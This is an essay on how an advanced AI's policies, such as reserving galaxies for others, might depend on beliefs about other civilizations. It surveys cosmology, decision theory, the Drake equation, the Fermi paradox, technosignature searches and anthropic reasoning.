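# How beliefs about other civilizations should shape an advanced AI's policies

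## The question and the ideas it needs

Nobody knows whether any civilization exists besides our own. Astronomers have found no sign of one, but intelligent life may be extremely rare, or it may be common but too distant, too recent or too quiet to detect. So far the question has made little practical difference. It could start to matter if people build an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than themselves, because such a system might be able to send self-copying spacecraft to other galaxies. It would then have to decide how soon to leave, what to do with the matter and energy it reached, and how to treat other agents, including some it could never meet. Some of these choices depend on whether the universe is empty or crowded, and whoever makes them will probably have to do so before finding out.

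An AI might face the problem if it forms its own view of how common civilizations are and acts on that view. Its designers face the problem earlier, when they choose what the AI will value, how it will reason, and whether it should act on beliefs about aliens at all. Suppose an AI concluded, by sound reasoning, that it ought to leave half of its galaxies to others. Its designers might accept every step of the reasoning and still not want an AI that would do this without asking.

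The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes mainly for AI designers in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He compares them to parents, who have moral and prudential reasons to raise good citizens. The authority he has in mind is a "cosmic host", his term for whatever powerful beings have preferences that prevail at the largest scale. He also thinks that designers who leave hard questions to a wiser successor need one that is already disposed to act on the answers. So a designer who leaves these questions to an AI still decides something about what the AI will care about when it answers them.

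### How far anything leaving Earth could get

The *reachable universe* is the region that something leaving Earth now could ever get to. It is finite, and much smaller than the region we can see, because space is expanding. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but different groups are moving apart faster and faster. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between them will eventually double every 12 billion years.

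This sets a limit on how many galaxies a ray of light can pass. Light always moves at the same speed, but the gaps between galaxies keep growing. Once the doubling is regular, the ray passes half as many galaxies in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total therefore never exceeds a certain number, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years today. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. Cubing the ratio of the two distances gives the share of its volume that we can still reach, about 4.5%, so more than 95% is already permanently out of reach. The reachable part contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. It shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, and in some 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our own group will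 be left in it.

These figures assume travel at the speed of light. At a fraction *f* of that speed, the radius is multiplied by *f* and the volume by *f* cubed. Craft that average 80% of light speed could therefore reach about half of the region, and craft that average 10% could reach a thousandth of it. Beyond half the radius, about 8.2 billion light-years, a probe can arrive but neither it nor any signal from it can get back to Earth. An AI that sends probes further than that can't wait for their reports before deciding how the probes should behave.

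Civilizations from outside the reachable universe could enter it. A civilization that starts spreading today at light speed, from as far as 33 billion light-years away, could reach some place that we could also reach. That distance is twice the radius of the reachable universe, so it encloses eight times the volume, and we can never visit most of the galaxies from which a rival might now set out. A civilization that started earlier could come from even further away.

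All of this depends on an assumption about dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives the acceleration. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model, *w* is always −1. According to Ord, a constant value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. There would be no limit if *w* were above −1/3, and if it were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

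Recent measurements cast some doubt on the assumption. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined data from supernovae, galaxy surveys and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and found a best fit 3.0 standard deviations away from constant dark energy. They call this a "weak preference" for dark energy that changes. In their fit, *w* is −0.82 today and rising. If the fitted line is extended into the future, *w* passes −1/3 when space has stretched to about 1.8 times its present scale. But the line is a convenient summary of the past, and no theory behind it implies that it should continue. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), which examines a similar fit, treats the drift of *w* towards large positive values as odd and looks for physical models that avoid it.

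The universe could also collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, used one simple model of fading dark energy to calculate a 93.8% probability that expansion will eventually reverse. That probability is conditional on the model and its starting assumptions. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, a magazine account of the new evidence, calls collapse a remote possibility, which seems closer to what the evidence supports. For now, 16.5 billion light-years is the sensible figure to plan with, though an AI would want to measure dark energy again before relying heavily on it.

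### Four things one might believe

The question of whether we are alone can mean several things. Here, an *expanding civilization* is one, biological or artificial, that spreads to other galaxies at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Given this definition, four cases cover most of what matters to policy.

In *empty reach*, no other expanding civilization ever enters the reachable universe, though it might contain civilizations that don't expand. In *shared reach*, other civilizations are expanding inside the reachable universe, or will be. The evidence about which case is true comes from astronomy and biology. It includes how many planets could support life, how hard the steps from chemistry to technology are, and the fact that we see no engineered galaxies. Bostrom thinks we are most likely not alone in the cosmos as a whole, but says civilizations elsewhere in the observable universe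 are "arguably not even likely".

His confidence about the cosmos has other sources. One is the case for *unreachable others*, agents so far away, or in universes so separate, that no signal can ever pass between them and us. This case depends on the total size of everything that exists. Space looks flat, or very nearly so, and a flat universe that has the simplest shape and is much the same everywhere is infinite and contains every kind of civilization that has any chance of arising. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* repeats a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that in such a universe an identical copy of you lives about 10 to the power of 10^29 metres away. Measurements cannot establish that space extends nearly that far. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a lower bound on its size, with 99% confidence, of roughly 7.7 times the observable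 universe. If a region the size of the observable universe has only a one in a million chance of producing a civilization, eight times as much space still leaves others very unlikely. The case for unreachable others therefore depends on inferring that space continues well past anything measured, or on physical theories that imply many universes.

Another possibility is that *simulators* run our world on a computer. The main argument for this relies very little on astronomy. If advanced civilizations run great numbers of simulated histories, then most observers with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we should take seriously the possibility that we do too. Unlike unreachable others, simulators could presumably intervene whenever they liked, though their purposes might give them reasons not to.

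Exactly one of empty reach and shared reach is true, and either is compatible with unreachable others, simulators, or both. We could be the only expanding civilization ever to exist in our 20 billion galaxies, in an infinite universe full of others, inside a program that somebody else is running. It is easy to confuse an argument for one case with an argument for another. For example, "The universe is so big that there must be someone out there" is a decent argument for unreachable others but a poor one for shared reach, because most of the universe is too far away for anyone there to ever reach us.

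The cases aren't wholly independent, though. If we live in a simulation, the distant galaxies may be little more than scenery, and counting planets is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord points out that if dark energy fades and the limit on travel disappears, any expanding civilization in a large enough universe eventually meets others, however small the chance of one arising, as long as it isn't zero. Much of the evidence for unreachable civilizations would then become evidence for shared reach.

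### When a belief makes a difference

A choice depends on a belief only if changing the belief would change which option is best. A belief can affect how much is at stake, or how one feels about the choice, without changing the best option.

The choice of how much to set aside for others passes the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could leave 10 galaxies unused for anyone who turns up later. In empty reach, nobody turns up and the AI has given up 10 galaxies for nothing. In shared reach, the reserve prevents a conflict in which the AI would have lost 100. If *p* is the probability of shared reach, the reserve is worth making when 100*p* is greater than 10, so when *p* is above 10%. An AI that revises *p* from 2% to 40% should therefore start setting galaxies aside. A further revision to 90% wouldn't change that decision, though it might change the best size for the reserve.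 It is therefore worth finding the threshold before putting much effort into estimating *p*.

Whether to avoid destroying oneself by accident fails the test, because the answer doesn't depend on beliefs about other civilizations. An experiment with no benefit might wipe out the AI and everyone on Earth. In empty reach, that would leave 20 billion galaxies with no expanding civilization. In shared reach, others might fill some of the gap, but the accident would still be a loss, though a smaller one, provided the AI expects to do some good by its own standards. Unreachable others and simulators don't make the accident attractive either. How much effort to put into safety rather than something else is a separate choice, and it may well depend on who else is out there.

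Whether beliefs about aliens matter can also depend on the agent. Two AIs with the same beliefs can disagree about this because they have different views on what it means for an act to have a good result, or on how to add up the good in a world.

### Choosing alongside a near-copy

The disagreement about acts is clearest in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes this version. You and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but you know that you both reason in the same way.

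| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | nothing for you, $1,001,000 for the twin |
| **You defect** | $1,001,000 for you, nothing for the twin | $1,000 each |

Under *causal decision theory*, you judge an act by what it causes. Your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get $1,000 more by defecting. So you defect, your twin does the same, and you each get $1,000.

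In *evidential decision theory*, you judge an act by what it would be evidence for. If you cooperate, that is strong evidence that your twin has cooperated too, so you can expect $1,000,000. If you defect, you can expect $1,000, so you cooperate.

The twin does not have to be an exact copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose choices match only 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, the evidential calculation then gives cooperating an expected value of $800,000 and defecting $201,000. Cooperating comes out ahead whenever the choices match more than 50.05% of the time, a threshold that is so low only because the reward for mutual cooperation is so large compared with the extra $1,000. On the causal calculation, defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more at every level of similarity.

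Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s and have not settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause one. The usual objection to causal theory is that people who act on such signs end up richer, and the usual reply is that a situation can reward people for being irrational. Evidential theory has a problem too. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking to avoid evidence that he has the lesion, which does nothing for his health. Yudkowsky and Soares propose their functional theory partly so that an agent can both cooperate with its twin and smoke. In this theory, the agent chooses the output of the procedure that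 it and its twin both run.

Some causal theorists accept that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even when acting on it later is irrational. A designer who holds the causal theory could therefore still have reason to build an AI that cooperates with its near-copies, if those copies, or others who predict what it will do, respond to how it was built. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents in another universe, because the design can't affect them.

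In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai invented, an agent acts as if it had made its choice before observing anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, judged by the agent's beliefs at that earlier point. An updateless agent cooperates with its twin because both are carrying out the same plan. It differs from an evidential reasoner when keeping to the plan would now leave it worse off. Suppose Alice has threatened to hunt down Bob if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only leave her worse off, so on causal or evidential grounds she lets it go. An updateless Alice goes after him if, on her earlier beliefs, being that sort of person would have deterred thieves often enough to be worth it. An updateless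 AI might similarly fix what it will do if the region it can reach turns out to be empty and what it will do if other civilizations share that region, then keep to the plan after finding out which is true, even if the plan is then to its disadvantage.

The decision theories disagree most about civilizations the AI can't reach. Nothing the AI does can affect them, so a causal reasoner has no reason to cooperate with them. For an evidential or updateless reasoner, distant agents who think in a similar way are somewhat like the twin in the other room, so cooperating with them is at least worth considering.

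The remaining disagreement is about how to add up the good. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of individuals.

Suppose an AI could fill its galaxies with new lives, each at a welfare of 5 on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. A total utilitarian is in favour, whoever else exists, because the welfare of unreachable others adds the same amount to the total whether or not the AI creates the new lives (at least while the sums are finite). For an average utilitarian, the answer depends on how well everyone else is doing. If the rest of the universe averages 3, the new lives raise the average, and if it averages 8, they lower it. So unreachable others can change what an average utilitarian should do even if she accepts causal decision theory and has no interest in cooperating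 with them. The two views also differ over space that other civilizations could reach too. Combining each view with a non-causal decision theory, the Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that a total utilitarian should act as though many other expanding civilizations are on their way, and an average utilitarian as though there are probably none. This is because a crowded universe contains more agents in our position making the same choice, and a total utilitarian counts everything they achieve together, while an average utilitarian divides it among a larger population.

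## Estimating how common civilizations are from the silence of the sky

Most attempts to estimate how common civilizations are start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to guess how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect. It multiplies seven factors: the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

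Suppose ten stars form each year, all of them have planets, one system in ten has a habitable planet, life starts on half of these, intelligence evolves on one in ten of the planets with life, and one in ten of those produces a detectable civilization. If civilizations stay detectable for a million years, the galaxy contains 5,000 of them. But if life starts on only one habitable planet in a trillion, the same calculation gives one civilization for every 100 million galaxies. Astronomers have a fair idea of the first three factors, but nobody knows how often life starts on habitable planets.

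In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions where everybody was. The apparent conflict between expecting many civilizations and seeing no sign of any became known as the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the conflict comes from using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation, as if the guesses were certain.

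"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, because it isn't very unusual for several factors to be small at once. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median is only about nine.

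For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues first recombined published estimates of each factor. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own ranges for the factors instead, those chances rose to 52% and 38%. With these ranges, the mean number of civilizations per galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32.

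Nearly all of this comes from the origin of life. They use a bell curve, measured in powers of ten, to describe how often life starts on a habitable planet. The curve is centred on once per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The other six factors multiply to about 3,000 at the middle of their ranges, so for us to be alone in the observable universe, life would have to start on fewer than about one in 30 trillion habitable planets. That is 13.5 powers of ten below the centre of the curve, but the curve is so wide that 39% of it lies even lower.

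### Has the paradox been dissolved?

One published objection is that this width is arbitrary. Reducing the standard deviation from 50 powers of ten to 10 lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 10%, and reducing it to 5 lowers the chance to less than 1%. The critic prefers to assume that life starts on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets. That range, with somewhat more optimistic values for a few other factors, gives a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and practically no chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The critic also checked six of the lowest estimates taken from the literature and reported that four didn't match their sources, which is a reason to put less weight on the 30% and 10%.

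Part of the objection is about the method. A fraction can't be more than 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to 0, so extra uncertainty mostly makes civilizations look rarer. If chemists think of a new way life might have started, that should make life seem more likely, so it would be a mistake only to widen the probability distribution.

Still, there is a good reason for the curve to be very wide. Suppose the simplest molecule that can copy itself is a chain of 20 units, each of which must be one particular kind out of four. A random chain of that length is right about once in 10^12 tries. If the molecule needs 100 units, a random chain is right about once in 10^60 tries. A fivefold uncertainty in the length therefore makes the odds uncertain by 48 powers of ten. The critic replies that early life probably relied on catalysts, or on some other process that made the search much shorter. That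 may well be true, but the low values are hard to rule out until someone demonstrates such a process.

The other evidence that life starts easily is that it appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains why this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the later steps to intelligence usually take a very long time, intelligent observers will arise only on planets where life started early. The brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, which would rule out the critic's suggestion that we could just as well have found ourselves on an Earth twice as old.

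The objection does show that the 52% and 38% figures reflect judgements about chemistry, and that someone with good grounds for thinking that life starts easily should have much lower figures. A range that starts at 1% needs such grounds, and I know of none in the timing of life on Earth.

### Hard steps

Even where life starts, intelligence may not evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the Sun's life. This looks like a coincidence, because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with how long a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last. In that case it would almost never appear, but wherever it did, it would have appeared before the star died, and probably not very early.

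He attributed this to a few *hard steps*. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Candidates include the origin of life, the first complex cells (those with a nucleus, as in animals and plants) and human intelligence. If four such steps must happen in order, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening at some point while a planet is habitable, the chance of all four happening is one in a trillion. Only one of the 24 possible orders works, so about one planet in 24 trillion completes the sequence.

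The model also predicts timing. With *n* hard steps, the chance of having finished them all by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, so the planets that finish tend to do so late, with about 1/(*n* + 1) of their habitable time left. Earth's habitable time is around 5.2 billion years in total, and about one billion remain, which fits four steps. (Carter first suggested one or two, because he thought Earth had much longer left.) On planets that finish, the steps are also spaced fairly evenly, however hard each one is, so we can't use the spacing to tell a step that normally takes a hundred billion years from one that normally takes a hundred billion times as long.

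Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) quantified the argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. For each transition, they started with a prior on the expected waiting time that ranged from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10^10 billion years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition succeeded. With three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), they were 94% confident that a planet like Earth has less than a one in 10^12 chance of producing intelligence, and 70% confident that the chance is less than one in 10^24, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

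Before the update on the fossil dates, the same starting assumptions already gave 49% and 16%. The dates made a real difference, but they can only show that waiting times are long. The starting assumptions determine how much weight goes to extremely long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that you would have to cap the waiting times at 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has better than a one in ten chance, and they find such a cap unreasonable. They also note that their conclusion would not hold under the self-indication assumption, which corrects for our own existence by favouring worlds with more observers.

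The main challenge comes from Earth scientists Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They question the main reason for thinking that any particular step was hard, which is that it seems to have happened only once. It may have happened at other times and left no surviving evidence. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately, about 100 million years ago. They know of only three such species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have found out. Alternatively, the first success may have prevented later ones, as when the first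 photosynthesisers to produce oxygen took over the habitat that rivals would have needed.

Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently. The air has had enough oxygen to support people for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Nothing like us could have evolved before then, so we may have appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed. In that case, the coincidence Carter noticed depends on how fast a planet builds up oxygen and needn't involve luck in evolution.

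This seems to me a serious problem for Carter's argument, though Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. They also accept that the rise of oxygen could have been unlikely, in which case there would still be hard steps in geology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen, and it still put more than 60% of the probability on odds below one in 10^12.

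If Mills and colleagues are completely right about timing, we lose a reason to think that intelligence is rare but gain little reason to think it is common. We would return to roughly the wide uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues started from. Finding a second, independent origin of life, on Mars for instance, would reduce that uncertainty much more, because it would rule out very low probabilities of life starting.

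### Updating on the fact that nobody has arrived

None of the estimates so far is based on the Fermi observation, which is that we see no sign of other civilizations. Suppose there are *N* planets from which a civilization could have reached our galaxy by now, and each had a probability *f* of producing one that did. The probability that none arrived is (1 − *f*)^*N*.

To estimate *N*, one can start from the rate at which Earth-like planets have formed, assume that a civilization takes about 4.5 billion years to appear on one, and count the planets from which craft travelling at 80% of light speed could have reached us by now. One such calculation gives 1.74 × 10^16.

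| *f* | Expected number of arrivals (*Nf*) | Probability that nobody came |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 17.4 | 3 × 10^-8 |
| 10^-17 | 0.174 | 0.84 |
| 10^-20 | 0.000174 | 0.9998 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the figure in the last column, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If you initially thought the three values equally likely, their probabilities become about 1.5 in 100 million for 10^-15, 46% for 10^-17, and 54% for 10^-20.

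The update therefore puts a rough upper limit on *f* of 1/*N*, or about 6 × 10^-17. It nearly eliminates values far above that limit and barely affects values far below it. If the estimate of *N* is wrong by a factor of ten, the limit moves by the same factor.

The critic's optimistic range is hard to reconcile with the ceiling. If life starts on at least one habitable planet in 100, and intelligence arises on at least one in 10,000 of the planets with life, then at least one habitable planet in a million produces intelligence. The ceiling would then require that no more than about one in 17 billion of the resulting civilizations expanded across intergalactic space. Sandberg and colleagues note more generally that explanations such as self-destruction have to be extremely reliable, and that it would hardly help if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves. In this sense the paradox remains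 for anyone confident that life and intelligence are common.

For everyone else, *f* may be below the ceiling, but other civilizations could still turn up in the reachable universe despite today's empty sky. They may have started too recently or too far away to have got here, and the region from which they could still enter the reachable universe holds many more planets than *N*. As a rough guess, suppose that others will turn up if *f* is within a factor of 1,000 of the ceiling, and that nobody will if it is lower. Using Sandberg and colleagues' curve for the origin of life, with middling values for everything else, about 6% of the probability left after updating on the empty sky falls in that range. If the curve's standard deviation is 10 powers of ten instead of 50, the figure is more than 40%.

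The difference between these two figures could change an AI's decision. In the earlier example, leaving 10 galaxies unused was worthwhile if the probability of shared reach was above 10%, and the figures are on opposite sides of that threshold. They differ only because of an opinion about how uncertain to be about chemistry. Neither is corrected for the fact that we exist, and that correction could change both a great deal.

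What counts as the observation also matters. Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimates on several versions of it:

| What we take ourselves to have observed | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at any of 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
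| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence alone is therefore weak evidence. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of planets that gain and lose life, intelligence and technology over time. We have been listening for only about 65 years, and they assume that signals are detectable from at most hundreds of light-years away. Across a wide range of values for the unknowns, the median chance that we would have received a signal by now was 42%. It fell below 6% when they assumed that planets usually take about as long as Earth did to develop life, intelligence and technology.

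Sandberg and colleagues also asked which factors in the Drake equation we should revise because of the silence. The median fraction of planets with life falls the most, by a factor of between 7 and 10^37 depending on the version of the observation, because it was the most uncertain factor to begin with. The median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of two at most. The silence is therefore a poor reason to expect that we will soon destroy ourselves.

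### Civilizations that nobody would notice

The strong updates assume that we would know if others had come. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes civilizations that spread widely but make no visible changes to the places they take, so we could be living in the territory of one without knowing it. They let new life evolve and step in only to stop it from becoming a rival. They might do this to study emerging civilizations, to avoid being found, or because a thinly spread society is easier to hold together.

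The effect on the update depends on whether civilizations choose independently to stay quiet. If 99% of expanding civilizations are quiet, each for its own reasons, the other 1% would still be visible, so the upper limit on *f* rises only by a factor of 100. If instead there is a probability *s* that all of them are quiet, because every advanced civilization comes to accept the same reason for it, then the probability of seeing nobody is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)^*N*. With *s* at 10%, the probability of silence when *f* is 10^-15 rises from 3 × 10^-8 to about 0.1. Starting again from three equally likely values, 10^-15 now ends up with a probability of 5%, whereas before it was practically ruled out.

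Such universal agreement may sound far-fetched, since one defiant faction could break it. Vinding answers that a quiet majority could keep defectors in check, and that the first civilization to expand in a region could impose its policy on everyone who came later, perhaps across a billion light-years. I find the second point more convincing because it needs only one civilization to choose quiet. But that civilization would still have to keep the policy up for billions of years and leave most of the energy around it unused.

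The post *Hidden universal expansion* describes a related idea, that civilizations expand quickly and then sleep until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. But as the post points out, even a sleeping civilization would want machines to gather gas and stop stars from drifting away, and we would probably see the results.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also expects expansion to be quiet, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Vinding's. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and probes that build a few more of themselves at each stop could cross the galaxy in some 10 million years, less than 0.1% of its age. Since this takes so little energy and time, Ivliev reasons, every old civilization with self-sustaining industry in space would have done it, and we should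 find small artefacts nearby. We have found none, so he infers that probably no such civilization arose where it could have reached us. That inference depends on a thorough search, but nobody has searched the solar system carefully enough to rule out a dormant 10-kilogram object.

If most civilizations never leave their own star, the galaxy could hold thousands of them without our having noticed. That would undermine the update from the sky's silence if we were estimating how many civilizations exist, but it doesn't affect shared reach, which requires expansion. An AI that sets out for other stars might still find somebody living there.

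### What searches for alien engineering have found

A civilization that collects a star's light has to get rid of the energy, and most of it should come out as infrared heat. Astronomers call any large set of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, even if it is only a swarm of satellites. A galaxy full of them would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared than an ordinary galaxy.

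The first big survey for waste heat from other civilizations used WISE, an infrared space telescope, to examine about 100,000 galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reports that none of them converted more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. That excludes only the most extreme engineering, because ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

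Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, looked for smaller amounts of waste heat in 19,617 galaxies. They report that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at about room temperature. I think this limit is too strong. They count the roughly 18,600 galaxies whose total infrared glow is too faint to include that much waste heat, and treat each as a search that found nothing. But a galaxy producing that much waste heat would be too bright to be counted, so it would drop out of the sample and never be recorded as a detection. The data do show that about 95% of the 19,617 galaxies are not producing this much waste heat. The other 1,000 or so remain undecided, as do the galaxies that Huang and colleagues had already removed because their colours suggested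 a bright central black hole or a burst of star formation.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, make a similar complaint about those removals, and add that a method of this kind can't pick out candidates. They studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data, and in galaxies with little star formation they could detect it when it reached 4–5% of the starlight. They found no waste heat in the original data, and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have Dyson spheres collecting a quarter of their starlight. This bound is much looser than Huang and colleagues' because the sample is small, but I trust it more.

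*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched star catalogues for Dyson spheres in our galaxy and proposed some candidates. Curtis and colleagues cite this work and later searches as showing that such structures are rare.

All these surveys could miss many civilizations. The galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are typically about 270 million light-years away, so we see them as they were that long ago and can't yet see any engineering that started since. None of the surveys would detect a galaxy where civilizations use 1% of the starlight. The surveys also cover only a small fraction of the galaxies we could reach. If 100,000 randomly chosen galaxies contain no engineered ones, the true share could still be as high as three in 100,000, which would be 600,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within our reach.

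## Correcting the estimate for the fact that we exist

Given that we see no signs of other civilizations, the probability that expanding ones will turn up within our reach is about 6% or more than 40%, depending on one's view of the chemistry. Neither figure accounts for the fact that a civilization arose on Earth. That fact may be evidence that civilizations arise easily, since we would expect it if they did. But it may be no evidence at all, because only members of a civilization can ask the question, and they would find that one had arisen on their own planet however rare civilizations were. Philosophers call problems like this *anthropic*. They have not agreed on a solution, and the choice between the main candidates can move the probability that others will turn up within our reach from about 15% to more than 99%.

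### Two probabilities and a price

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) compares the candidates with a thought experiment. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person in a room. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people in separate rooms, both identical to the room used for heads. You wake up in one of these rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

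Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from those in a chosen *reference class*, such as the people this machine creates. Somebody was going to wake up whichever way the coin fell, so waking up is no evidence about how it fell, and the probability of tails is still 1/2.

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. If a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails, there are three possible observers, each equally likely to be you, so the probability of tails is 2/3. In general, SIA favours a possibility in proportion to the number of observers like you that it contains.

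Armstrong's own proposal, *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and is a method for finding the right choice. Suppose the machine offers each person a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On tails there are two buyers, who are identical and will therefore choose alike. A total utilitarian adds up both people's gains. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so she buys at any price below 67p. An average utilitarian divides the gain on tails between the two people. His expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so he buys only below 50p.

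A person who believed in SIA and thought only about her own coupon would also pay up to 67p, and one who believed in SSA would pay up to 50p. So the total utilitarian bets as if SIA were true, and the average utilitarian bets as if SSA were true, though both still think the coin was fair. Selfish people can bet either way, depending on whom they would count as themselves.

ADT belongs to the same family as the updateless theory described earlier. It relies on the two people's choices being linked, and Armstrong points out that the belief that they are linked is self-confirming. Two identical people who both expect to choose alike will do so, while two who both expect to choose differently will still choose alike and be wrong.

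A designer could accidentally count the copies twice. Suppose a total utilitarian adopts SIA's probability of 2/3 and also adds up the gains of both buyers. She values the coupon at ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* and will pay up to 80p. At that price, the two buyers on tails gain 40p between them and the single buyer on heads loses 80p, so her policy loses an average of 20p per toss. An AI could combine SIA with causal decision theory, or ordinary probabilities with linked choices, but it shouldn't combine SIA with linked choices.

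### Three guesses about the stars

Suppose you think it equally likely that one civilization arises per 10^10, 10^20 or 10^30 stars. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. Suppose also that the whole universe has 10^40, so that it contains civilizations under all three hypotheses.

| One civilization per | Number in view | Number in the universe | Probability under SSA, given silence | Probability under SIA, given silence |
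|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 stars | 10^12 | 10^30 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10^20 stars | 100 | 10^20 | 50% | all but 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^30 stars | 10^-8 | 10^10 | 50% | 1 in 10^10 |

If travel between galaxies is possible, the silence rules out the first hypothesis. That hypothesis implies a trillion civilizations in view, most of them older than ours. Even if we expected only 100 of those to have reached us by now, the chance that none did would be about 4 × 10^-44. SIA favors this hypothesis over the second by a factor of 10^10, which is far too small to make up for that.

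With only 100 civilizations in view, silence isn't very surprising, since many of them would be too distant or too recent to have reached us. The table gives silence a probability of 1 under both remaining hypotheses. If that probability were only 1 in 10 under the second, SIA would still favour the second over the third by 10^9 to 1.

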